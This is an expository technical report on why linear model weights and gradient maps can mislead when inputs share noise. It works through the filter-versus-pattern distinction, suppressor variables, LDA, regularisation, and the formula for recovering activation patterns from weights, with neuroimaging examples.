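# Filters and patterns: why the weights and gradients of a model partly show noise cancellation

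## Linear models, gradients and a two-channel example

A linear model predicts a quantity, called the target, by multiplying each input by a fixed number, called its weight, and adding the results. People often rank the inputs by weight, taking a large weight to mean that an input matters for the prediction and a weight near zero to mean that it does not. This ranking can mislead when the inputs share a disturbance. An input may then have a large weight because it carries information about the target, or because it carries a copy of the disturbance, which the model can subtract from another input. The problem also affects neural networks, because a common way to explain a network's output is to compute a gradient, and the gradient of a linear model is its weights.

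Two channels are enough to produce the effect. Let the target $y$ be either +1 or −1, and let $e$ be a disturbance that has nothing to do with $y$. Channel 1 records the sum of the two, and channel 2 records only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = y + e, \qquad x_2 = e.$$

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a heartbeat as an example of $e$. One sensor picks up a brain response together with the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. Suppose $e$ is +3 half of the time and −3 the other half. There are then four equally likely cases.

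| $y$ | $e$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| −1 | +3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

A linear model that uses only channel 1 predicts $y$ poorly, because the channel's sign is wrong in two cases out of four and it accounts for only a tenth of the variation in $y$. Channel 2 alone does not help predict $y$ at all, since a reading of 3 comes with $y = +1$ exactly as often as with $y = -1$. But subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 removes the noise, giving $x_1 - x_2 = y + e - e = y$. The best weights are therefore $(1, -1)$, and no other pair recovers $y$ exactly. Half of the total weight is on channel 2, which contains no information about the target.

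Most of the terms used here come from Haufe and colleagues, and *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses them for almost the same example. The *signal* is the part of the input that varies with the target, here $(y, 0)$. The *distractor* is structured variation that carries no information about the target but overlaps with the signal, here $(e, e)$. The *filter* is the weight vector $w = (1, -1)$, which the model multiplies with the input to extract $y$. The *pattern* is the vector $a = (1, 0)$, which gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears in each channel. A model that computes the target from the data, $w^\top x = y$, is a *backward model*, because it reverses the process that produced the data, and its parameters are filters. A *forward model* describes that process itself, $x = ay + \text{noise}$, and its parameters are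 patterns.

The *covariance* of two quantities measures how far they vary together. It is the average product of their deviations from their own averages. In the table, $x_1$ has covariance 1 with $y$ and $x_2$ has covariance 0 with $y$, which reproduces the pattern. The covariance between the two channels is 9, and this is the only reason channel 2 is useful. If it were zero, channel 2 would have nothing to cancel and its best weight would be zero.

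The gradient of a model lists the derivatives of its output with respect to each input. Each derivative is how fast the output changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. For $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the derivatives are $w_1$ and $w_2$ whatever the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the gradient equals the weight vector. A *gradient map* is a picture that shows each derivative at the position of its input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made such maps for neural networks that classify photographs, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They motivated the method with a linear model, for which "the magnitude of elements of w defines the importance" of the corresponding pixels. Their method keeps the size of each derivative and drops its sign, so if we treat the two channels in our example as pixels, the map shows two equally bright spots.

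Simonyan and colleagues also gave a second interpretation, in which large derivatives mark the pixels where the smallest change affects the score the most. This is exactly right for the two-channel model, where adding 1 to $x_2$ and leaving $x_1$ alone lowers the output by 1. But the data never contain such a change. When the heartbeat gets stronger, both channels rise by the same amount and the output stays the same. Across the four rows of the table, the output is statistically independent of $x_2$. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, cite such examples as a reason to doubt whether it means anything definite to say that a model "uses" a feature or bases its decision on it.

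### Decoding the brain, and reading the weights as maps

This matters in practice to researchers who study brain recordings. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical potentials with up to 256 electrodes on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the blood-flow response to neural activity in small blocks of tissue, or voxels. *Testing for interactions in multivariate data* distinguishes *decoding*, which predicts an experimental variable from such recordings (for example, which hand a person is imagining moving), from *encoding*, which predicts brain activity from the experimental variable. Older analyses related each electrode or voxel to the experiment separately, whereas a decoder combines all of them and can therefore cancel noise that they share. EEG recordings contain a lot of shared noise because potentials from many sources add linearly at each electrode,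 and neighbouring electrodes record similar mixtures.

A brain–computer interface, which might let a paralysed patient communicate, has to be accurate, but nobody needs to interpret its weights. According to Hebart and Baker (2017), decoding spread quickly through neuroimaging once it became clear that it had other uses. Neuroscientists wanted to know where and when a mental process takes place in the brain. A linear decoder has one weight per electrode or voxel, and Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, describe drawing these weights on a picture of the head as the usual next step after training. They add that the resulting maps are hard to interpret, partly because the measurements are so strongly correlated. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who has to decide where to cut. A surgeon guided by classifier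 weights could remove tissue unrelated to the function in question and miss the tissue that is involved in it.

The effect also occurs in real data. *Characterizing multivariate decoding models based on correlated EEG spectral features* (McFarland, 2013) describes a spelling device that detects which item in a grid a user is attending to. A linear model had to distinguish target flashes from other flashes using two samples from a single electrode, one at the moment of the flash and one 240 milliseconds later. The early sample alone explained 0.4% of the variance and the late one 7.3%. Together they explained 55.9%, with weights of −0.155 and 0.171. These weights are nearly equal and opposite, like the $(1, -1)$ of the toy example, with two moments in time in place of two sensors. Read as response strengths, they would imply that the brain responded about as strongly at the moment of the flash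 as 240 milliseconds later, which is hard to believe. McFarland's explanation is that the early sample provides a baseline, which the model subtracts from the late one. This is an inference, because he did not observe the noise directly, but the jump from 7.3% to 55.9% would be hard to explain if the early sample were only a weak second source of information.

### Suppressor variables

McFarland calls the early sample a *suppressor variable*. The term is much older than brain decoding and comes from psychometrics, the statistics of mental tests. *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), a review by Tzelgov and Henik, traces it to Paul Horst, who noticed in 1941 that a variable with no correlation to the outcome can still improve a prediction if it correlates with the other predictors. Horst chose the name because the variable suppresses irrelevant variation in those predictors.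 Mendershausen had described much the same thing in 1939 as a "clearing variate". Horst later used pilot selection as an illustration. Verbal ability had almost no correlation with navigational skill, yet including it improved the prediction of that skill from a test of technical ability. Candidates with good verbal ability presumably scored better on the technical test for reasons unrelated to navigational skill, and the regression gave verbal ability a negative weight to correct for this.

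Lubin and then Darlington later extended the term "suppressor variable" to some variables that do correlate with the outcome, and Conger proposed a revised definition in 1974. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) note that the definitions in the literature partly contradict one another, and they adopt a broad causal definition that also includes informative variables. In this report, a suppressor variable is a feature that is statistically independent of the target but improves prediction by helping to remove noise from another feature, and channel 2 is the simplest possible case.

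Everyday examples of suppressors are easy to find. Haufe and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, imagine a disease whose frequency is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a reading that is unremarkable at seventy may be worrying at twenty-five, and a good model has to correct for this. If the baseline rises with age, a linear model makes the correction by giving age a negative weight. Someone who interprets that weight as the effect of age on the disease will wrongly conclude that growing older protects against it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a similar case in which the normal level of a physiological marker of a disease differs between the sexes. Lighting and weather can also be suppressors in photographs.

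The two-channel arrangement entered EEG analysis in *Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* (2005), by Parra and colleagues, which describes two situations where a weighted sum of electrodes beats any single electrode. In the first, both electrodes pick up the same source, each with its own independent noise. Weights of $(1, 1)$ double the signal while the noise partly averages out, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 3 decibels, a factor of two. In the second, electrode 1 records a mixture of two sources and electrode 2 records only the unwanted one, so weights of $(1, -1)$ isolate the wanted source. Parra and colleagues were explaining how to extract a source, and the weights suit that purpose.

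A minus sign is not a reliable mark of a noise-cancelling channel. If the disturbance enters channel 1 with the opposite sign, so that $x_1 = y - e$ and $x_2 = e$, a variant that Haufe and colleagues use in 2026, the best weights are $(1, 1)$, the same as for two electrodes that both carry the signal. The size of a weight is not reliable either. If channel 1 is again $y + e$ but channel 2 picks up the disturbance at half strength, $x_2 = e/2$, the model has to double channel 2 before subtracting it. The weights become $(1, -2)$, so the channel without any signal has twice the weight of the informative one. Telling these situations apart requires the data, or some knowledge of how the data arose, in addition to the weights.

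*On the Interpretability of Linear Multivariate Neuroimaging Analyses* (Biessmann, 2012), written for a December 2012 workshop on machine learning and neuroimaging, is about the relationship between filters and patterns. Haufe, Biessmann and five colleagues covered the subject at greater length in an October 2013 preprint, published in *NeuroImage* in 2014. Their paper gave the field its standard examples and a general procedure for converting filters into patterns. Later work on gradient maps for neural networks, including that of Kindermans and colleagues, builds on this paper.

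### Suppressors and confounders

People who inspect models for faults are usually looking for something else, a *confounder*. The two are easy to mix up, since both can lead a model to put weight on a feature that seems to have no business in the prediction. Causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from cause to effect, separate them:

- Confounder: $X_1 \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$
- Suppressor: $Y \rightarrow X_1 \leftarrow X_2$

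In the first diagram, a common cause $C$ influences both the feature $X_1$ and the target $Y$. $X_1$ is therefore informative about $Y$, but only as long as $C$ keeps operating in the same way. The second diagram has no common cause. The target and the suppressor $X_2$ both influence $X_1$, which makes $X_1$ a *collider*, a variable where two arrows meet. $X_2$ and $Y$ are connected only through $X_1$, so $X_2$ gives information about $Y$ only once $X_1$ is known. If the disturbance $e$ in the two-channel example could take any value, not only +3 and −3, a reading of $x_2 = 3$ alone would still reveal nothing about $y$. A reading of $x_1 = 4$ alone would leave two possibilities, $y = +1$ with $e = 3$ and $y = -1$ with $e = 5$. Learning that $x_2 = 3$ would rule out the second, so $y$ would have to be $+1$.

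Martin and Haufe have a more lifelike version. A patient ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading $G$ depends on the carbohydrates in the breakfast, $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$), and on random noise $U$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

They assume that 15% of patients have diabetes and that the noise has a standard deviation of 10. After a breakfast with $C = 60$, readings average 109 for patients without diabetes and 149 for patients with it, so a patient with a reading of 137 has about an 81% probability of diabetes. After a breakfast with $C = 100$, the averages are 125 and 165, and the same reading puts the probability below 1%. The probability falls because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading, not because it protects against diabetes.

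The example depends on $Y$ causing $X_1$. If $X_1$ caused $Y$ instead, $X_2$ would influence the target through $X_1$ and would ordinarily not be independent of it. In brain research, the causal direction depends on the experiment, because a stimulus on a screen causes brain activity, while brain activity causes a hand movement. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015), by Weichwald and colleagues, gives separate rules for stimulus-based and response-based experiments, because knowing whether a model encodes or decodes is not enough to interpret it causally.

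The same object can fit either diagram. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some of which carried a translucent watermark. In one training set the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a confounder. In another it appeared on half of the images of each kind, so it was uninformative about the animal. It could still act as a suppressor, because a network that detects the watermark can in principle subtract it from the image of the animal underneath. The networks were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those trained on the first set scored 0.92 on new images with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Those trained on the balanced set scored about 0.89 on both tests. These scores don't show whether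 the balanced networks subtracted the watermark or ignored it, but they do show that training with a confounder can hurt performance when the confounder is distributed differently in new images.

An engineer would therefore want to remove a model's dependence on a confounder. But removing its dependence on a suppressor makes the predictions worse, because without channel 2, the two-channel model again explains a tenth of the variation in $y$. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) points out that explanation methods in practice do not distinguish confounders from suppressors, and a bright spot in a gradient map could come from either.

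## How an optimal linear model sets its weights

The best weights, or filter, of a linear model depend on how each input varies with the target and on how the inputs vary with one another. The pattern depends only on how each input varies with the target, so any difference between the filter and the pattern comes from how the inputs vary with one another.

### Least squares

Least squares picks the weights with the smallest average squared error. If every variable has mean zero, that error is

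$$E\big[(y - w^\top x)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y) - 2\,w^\top \mathrm{Cov}(x,y) + w^\top \Sigma_x w.$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the data covariance matrix, a square table with the variance of each channel on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of channels everywhere else. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, which gives

$$\Sigma_x w = \mathrm{Cov}(x,y), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y).$$

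Each row of the left-hand equation has a plain meaning: the model's output must have the same covariance with that channel as the target has. In the two-channel example, $x_1$ has variance 10 (1 from $y$ and 9 from $e$), $x_2$ has variance 9, and their covariance is 9. The two rows are

$$10\,w_1 + 9\,w_2 = 1, \qquad 9\,w_1 + 9\,w_2 = 0.$$

Channel 2 has a weight of −1 because it has no covariance with the target. Its row therefore requires the output to have no covariance with channel 2 either. Any positive weight on channel 1 brings the disturbance into the output, and the disturbance covaries with channel 2. Only $w_2 = -w_1$ removes it, and the other row then gives $w_1 = 1$.

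### Linear discriminant analysis

Brain decoders often have to choose between two classes, and a standard tool for this is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It assumes that the inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with different means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance, since it describes the variation that remains when the class is fixed. To classify an input, LDA compares how probable it is under each class. The quadratic terms of the two Gaussians cancel because both contain the same $\Sigma$, leaving

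$$\log\frac{p(x \mid +)}{p(x \mid -)} = (\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top \Sigma^{-1} x + \text{constant}.$$

The weights are therefore $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. If the assumptions hold and the means and covariance are known exactly, no other classifier makes fewer errors. In *Single-Trial Analysis and Classification of ERP Components* (2011), a tutorial on classifying the brain's responses to single events, Blankertz, Lemm and colleagues found that EEG data satisfy the distributional assumptions fairly well, but they point out that the means and covariance are never known exactly.

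Least squares uses the covariance of all the data and LDA uses only the covariance within classes, yet their weights point in the same direction. Write $m = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ for the difference of the means. With two equally large classes labelled +1 and −1, $\Sigma_x = \Sigma + \tfrac14 mm^\top$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \tfrac12 m$. Putting both into the least-squares equation gives

$$\Sigma w = \left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\, m^\top w\right) m.$$

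The bracket is a number, so $w$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}m$, as in LDA. Vert (2011), in *Link between LDA and OLS*, proves the same result for classes of any size and any two numbers as labels. The two-channel example needs the least-squares version because all of its noise lies along one line, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

### What the inverse covariance does

The difference of the means, $m$, is proportional to the pattern. If the noise had the same variance in every channel and were uncorrelated between channels, $\Sigma$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the weights would be proportional to $m$. Any difference in direction between the weights and the pattern therefore comes from $\Sigma^{-1}$.

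Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the noise components along them are uncorrelated. Multiplying $m$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ splits it into components along these eigenvectors and divides each component by the noise variance in that direction. Components along very noisy directions shrink to nearly zero, so $w$ is close to perpendicular to the strongest noise. Haufe and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between amplifying the signal, for which the pattern itself is the best direction, and suppressing noise, which requires a different direction. One cannot tell from a single weight how much of it serves either purpose.

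Blankertz and colleagues saw this turn in EEG recordings from a spelling device, where a participant attends to one of six discs as they briefly grow in random order. Between 205 and 235 milliseconds after a disc grew, the difference between the responses to attended and unattended discs formed a smooth map with a broad focus at the centre of the head. The map of LDA weights for the same interval was much more intricate, with substantial weights at the back of the head, which does not contribute to this response. Replacing the noise covariance with a multiple of the identity turned the intricate map back into the smooth one.

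In a simulation from the same tutorial, two electrodes carried the class information, and a classifier using both had a 15% error rate. Blankertz and colleagues then added a rhythm from the back of the head to both electrodes, at 0.4 and 0.2 of its original strength, and the error rate rose to 37%. Including a third electrode, which recorded the rhythm but carried no class information, brought it down to 16%.

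### Rotating the distractor

In the two-channel example the disturbance has equal strength in both channels, so the distractor lies along the direction $(1, 1)$. Suppose instead that it lies along $(1, k)$, so that $x_1 = y + e$ and $x_2 = ke$. Perfect weights must let the signal through at full strength and cancel the distractor:

$$w^\top (1, 0) = 1, \qquad w^\top (1, k) = 0.$$

The solution is $w = (1, -1/k)$. It covers the two variants mentioned earlier: the half-strength copy ($k = 0.5$, weights $(1, -2)$) and the opposite-sign copy ($k = -1$, weights $(1, 1)$). As $k$ approaches zero, the weight on the empty channel grows without limit, although the signal stays the same.

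Changing the signal's strength, by contrast, scales both weights equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. If $y$ enters channel 1 at double strength, the weights become $(0.5, -0.5/k)$, which is the same direction at half the length. Wilming and colleagues give the general formula in their paper on linear ground-truth data. For a signal of strength $a_1$ in channel 1 and a distractor of strengths $d_1$ and $d_2$ in the two channels, the weights are $\big(1/a_1,\; -d_1/(a_1d_2)\big)$.

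Even moving the signal to another channel leaves the weights on the same line. With the distractor back at $(1, 1)$:

| Where the signal is | Pattern | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 only | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Both channels, weaker in channel 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, −2) |
| Channel 2 only | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Someone who sees two weights of equal size and opposite sign cannot tell these three cases apart. Kindermans and colleagues conclude from the same geometry that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. It does not always determine the direction fully. With two channels and one distractor, only one line is perpendicular to the distractor, but with a hundred channels there are many perpendicular directions, and the best one depends on the signal.

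Real channels also have noise of their own, which makes exact cancellation impossible. For a signal that appears only in channel 1, Wilming and colleagues derive the best weights in their theoretical paper as

$$w \propto \left(1,\; -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two channels and $c$ is its correlation. The quantity $c\,s_1/s_2$ is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of channel 1's noise from channel 2's. In effect, the model predicts the noise in channel 1 and subtracts the prediction. The weight on channel 2 is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. With $k = 0.1$ and no other noise, channel 2 would have a weight of −10. If it also had independent noise as strong as its faint copy of the disturbance, the weight would be −5, since half of channel 2's variation would then be useless for the prediction.

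### A Gaussian example

Haufe and colleagues use a second example in which the empty channel has the larger weight and a positive sign. The class means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so only channel 1 differs between the classes. The noise covariance is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

They chose these numbers to produce a particular weight vector. The determinant is $1.02 \times 0.15 - 0.30^2 = 0.063$, and the LDA formula gives

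$$w = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.30 \\ 0.30 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 7.1 \\ 14.3 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When the noise in channel 2 rises by one unit, the noise in channel 1 falls by $0.30/0.15 = 2$ units on average. Channel 2 gets a weight of 2 because of this slope, since adding channel 2 twice offsets the fall. The distance between the class means in the output $x_1 + 2x_2$ is still 3, but the noise variance drops from 1.02 to $1.02 - 4 \times 0.30 + 4 \times 0.15 = 0.42$.

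In the sample that Haufe and colleagues plot, the class label has a correlation of 0.83 with channel 1, 0.04 with channel 2, and 0.92 with the weighted sum. The true correlation for channel 2 is exactly zero, because its mean is the same in both classes, but a finite sample can easily give a value like 0.04. For these Gaussians, the increase from 0.83 to 0.92 cuts the share of wrong classifications from about 7% to about 1%. A gradient map of this classifier would show channel 2 twice as bright as channel 1.

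### Signal channels with a weight of zero or the wrong sign

So far the misleading weights have been on channels without any signal. Channels that do carry signal can mislead in the opposite way. Let the signal appear in channel 1 at strength 1 and in channel 2 at strength 0.5, and let the noise have variance 1 in both channels and correlation $r$. Up to a positive factor, the best weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -r \\ -r & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 - 0.5r \\ 0.5 - r \end{pmatrix}.$$

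The table lists these weights, rescaled so that channel 1 has weight 1. It also gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the output, which is the squared signal strength divided by the noise variance. Channel 1 alone has a ratio of 1.

| Noise correlation $r$ | Best weights | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | (1, 0.33) | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | (1, −0.5) | 1.25 |
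| 0.95 | (1, −0.86) | 3.08 |

At $r = 0.5$, channel 2 has zero weight, although it contains the signal at half strength. Subtracting half of channel 1 from channel 2 cancels the signal and leaves noise that is uncorrelated with the noise in channel 1. A model that already has channel 1 therefore can't use channel 2 to add signal or remove noise.

At $r = 0.8$ the two channels share more noise than signal, so channel 2 is more useful as a record of the noise. Its weight is negative, even though its reading rises with the signal. Someone who inferred the direction of the response from the weight's sign would wrongly report that activity there falls. The ratio of 1.25 is the same as for independent noise, so channel 2 is equally useful to the model in both cases, with weights of the same size and opposite signs.

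Haufe and colleagues note that such examples are easy to construct with more channels too, including filters with zero weight on most of the channels that matter. We can therefore infer little from the weights alone. Haufe and colleagues write that if both weights in a two-channel model are nonzero, the signal must be present in at least one of the channels. Even this inference assumes that the weights are optimal and not an accident of a small sample.

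### When filter and pattern agree

In the top row of the table, the weights $(1, 0.5)$ equal the pattern. The two agree whenever the noise is *isotropic*, meaning that it has equal variance in every channel and no correlation between channels. Such noise adds $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the variance of the output, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance in one channel and $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. The best filter is therefore the shortest vector that satisfies $w^\top a = 1$, and this vector points along the pattern $a$.

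Haufe and colleagues give uncorrelated channels as the condition for the weights to match the pattern, but the weights are fully proportional to the pattern only if the variances are also equal. When the noise is uncorrelated but its variance differs between channels, each weight is the pattern's entry divided by that channel's noise variance. The weights then have the correct zeros and signs but the wrong sizes. For example, if two channels have equally strong signals and one has twice the noise standard deviation, its weight is a quarter of the other's.

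Even in correlated data, the best filter for a particular signal can match its pattern. Blankertz and colleagues show that this happens when the directions of two sources are perpendicular. For example, if a signal lies along $(1, 1)$ and a distractor along $(1, -1)$, weights along $(1, 1)$ already cancel the distractor. In general, filter and pattern agree when the pattern is an eigenvector of the noise covariance. This is true of every pattern when the noise is isotropic, but only of patterns that happen to lie along an eigenvector when the noise is correlated.

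Gradient maps therefore reflect noise cancellation only in part, and how much depends on the data. In isotropic noise, the signal alone determines the direction of the weights, whereas in the noise-free two-channel example the distractor alone does. According to Haufe and colleagues, the channels in neuroimaging data are almost always correlated.

Whitening the features before training makes them uncorrelated, but it does not always remove a suppressor's influence from the optimal model. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines several whitening methods on a two-feature problem with a suppressor and finds that only partial regression does so. Whitened features are usually mixtures of the original ones, so some of the signal can end up in the feature that replaces the suppressor. For example, if the noise has variance 1 in both channels and correlation 0.8, and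 only channel 1 has signal, the best weights are $(1, -0.8)$. After symmetric whitening of the noise, which changes the features as little as possible, the best weights are $(1, -0.5)$, so the second weight is still not zero.

### Regularisation

People usually fit weights by minimising squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Adding this penalty, called *regularisation*, stops the model from fitting coincidences in a small sample. Two common penalties seem likely to make the weights easier to interpret.

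The *lasso* penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The channels that keep nonzero weights are not necessarily the ones with signal, because the lasso acts on the filter, while an assumption that the signal occupies few channels is about the pattern. Haufe and colleagues point out that a sparse filter can extract a signal that is spread over many channels, and a filter with many nonzero weights can extract a signal confined to one. In the examples above, the filter is $(1, 0)$ when $r = 0.5$, although the signal is in both channels, and $(1, -1)$ in the original example, although the signal is in only one.

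The lasso does not selectively remove suppressors either, since they may be necessary for good predictions. In the original two-channel example, increasing the lasso penalty shrinks both weights at nearly the same rate. Channel 2's weight reaches zero only when channel 1's weight has fallen to 1/19 of its original size.

The *ridge* penalty, $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, does act on the source of the problem. It changes the least-squares solution to

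$$w = (\Sigma_x + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y).$$

Adding $\lambda$ to every variance reduces the effect of correlations between channels on the weights. When $\lambda$ is very large, the matrix in brackets is almost a multiple of the identity and the weights become proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$, which for a single target is the pattern up to scale. *Cross-trait prediction accuracy of high-dimensional ridge-type estimators in genome-wide association studies* (2019) gives the same limit for genetic prediction, where the weights approach the estimates from relating each genetic variant to the trait separately.

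For the two-channel example, the ridge weights are proportional to $(9 + \lambda,\, -9)$. The last column below is the squared correlation between the output and $y$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Channel 2's weight relative to channel 1's | Variation in $y$ explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.9 | 92% |
| 9 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 81 | −0.1 | 12% |
| very large | near 0 | 10% |

Halving the misleading weight reduces the explained variation by more than two thirds. Once the weights resemble the pattern, the model predicts hardly better than channel 1 alone. Independent noise in each channel has the same effect on the weights as a ridge penalty, because both add a constant to every variance. Kindermans and colleagues use this equivalence to argue that structured distractors turn a trained model's weights away from the signal and unstructured noise pulls them back towards it.

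These figures assume that the covariances are known exactly. With little data the trade is more favourable, because part of what looks like noise cancellation is fitted to chance correlations. A covariance matrix for 385 features has more than 74,000 separate entries, and estimates from few samples make its large eigenvalues too large and its small ones too small. Blankertz and colleagues correct for this by *shrinkage*, replacing the estimated matrix $\hat\Sigma$ with

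$$(1 - \gamma)\,\hat\Sigma + \gamma\,\nu I,$$

where $\nu$ is the average eigenvalue and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ the weights are those of ordinary LDA, and at $\gamma = 1$ they are the difference between the class means. On one participant's data from the spelling device, with 385 features and 750 training samples, ordinary LDA made 25% errors and LDA with shrinkage made 4%. The value of $\gamma$ came from a formula that minimises the expected error in the covariance matrix. That formula moves the weights towards the pattern only as far as the uncertainty about the noise warrants, so a model with plenty of data keeps most of its noise-cancelling weights.

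## Recovering the pattern from the filter

Anyone who still has the data can calculate the pattern from the filter, but collecting more data does not turn a filter into a pattern. The calculation comes from writing the backward and forward models side by side.

Suppose a model computes $K$ outputs from $M$ channels. Haufe and colleagues call the outputs *factors*, and a two-class decoder has only one. Let $W$ be a matrix with one filter per column, and let $A$ be a matrix of the same size with the patterns as its columns. The two models are

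$$\text{backward: }\; \hat s = W^\top x, \qquad\qquad \text{forward: }\; x = A\hat s + \varepsilon.$$

The hat on $\hat s$ distinguishes the model's estimate from the true signal, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the data that the factors don't explain.

Researchers who know the target can also fit a forward model directly. The standard analysis of fMRI data does this by regressing each voxel's activity on the experimental variables. Whether a model is forward depends on what the experimenter controls and what they measure. In optogenetics, for example, experimenters switch neurons on with light and may record the resulting behaviour. The behaviour is then the data, so a forward model computes it from brain activity.

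### The theorem

The forward equation alone does not determine $A$, because $\varepsilon$ can absorb any error in it. Haufe and colleagues therefore add the condition that $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the factors, $E[\varepsilon \hat s^\top] = 0$. If a channel still rose and fell with a factor after subtracting $A\hat s$, then $A$ would have the wrong amount of that factor in that channel. Under this condition there is exactly one solution:

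$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the data covariance and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance of the factors.

The proof is short. Assume that all variables have mean zero, multiply the forward model by $\hat s^\top$ from the right, and take the average:

$$E[x\hat s^\top] = A\,E[\hat s\hat s^\top] + E[\varepsilon\hat s^\top] = A\Sigma_{\hat s}.$$

Putting the backward model into the left-hand side gives

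$$E[x\hat s^\top] = E[xx^\top]\,W = \Sigma_x W.$$

So $A\Sigma_{\hat s} = \Sigma_x W$, and multiplying on the right by $\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$ gives the theorem. The inverse exists as long as no factor is a weighted sum of the others. Reversing these steps shows that this $A$ leaves a residual uncorrelated with the factors, so a matching forward model always exists.

Multiplying the formula by $W^\top$ gives $W^\top A = I$, so each filter passes its own factor at full strength and blocks the others. Therefore $W^\top\varepsilon = \hat s - \hat s = 0$, and the filters pick up nothing from the residual. Any noise that gets through a filter is thus part of the factor, and the pattern describes where the signal and this leftover noise appear together.

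### One output

With a single output, $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is just the variance of that output, and the theorem becomes

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^\top \Sigma_x w} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}.$$

The divisor is the same for every channel, so the shape of the map depends only on each channel's covariance with the model's output. Each entry is the average change in a channel when the output rises by one unit. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) applies the formula to a model of bone strength and describes the result as an association with the model's score, not as a causal effect or a gradient.

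The formula completes the Gaussian example, where LDA gave the empty channel twice the weight of the informative one. The class means of ±1.5 add $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to channel 1's noise variance of 1.02, for a total of 3.27. Multiplying the data covariance by the filter gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

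In the second row, channel 2's variance contributes +0.30 and its covariance with channel 1 contributes −0.30, so the sum is zero. The output variance is also 2.67, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$. Only the channel that differs between the classes has a nonzero entry.

The weights alone would not have been enough. The earlier table had three signals in different places whose best weights all lay along $(1, -1)$. Their data covariances differ, and this is what separates them. When the signal is in both channels but weaker in channel 2, the calculation is

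$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9.5 \\ 9.5 & 9.25 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and when it is only in channel 2,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A reader who has only a published weight map can't recover the pattern. With the data, the calculation takes little compute even for very many features, because it needs only one covariance per feature, not the whole matrix $\Sigma_x$.

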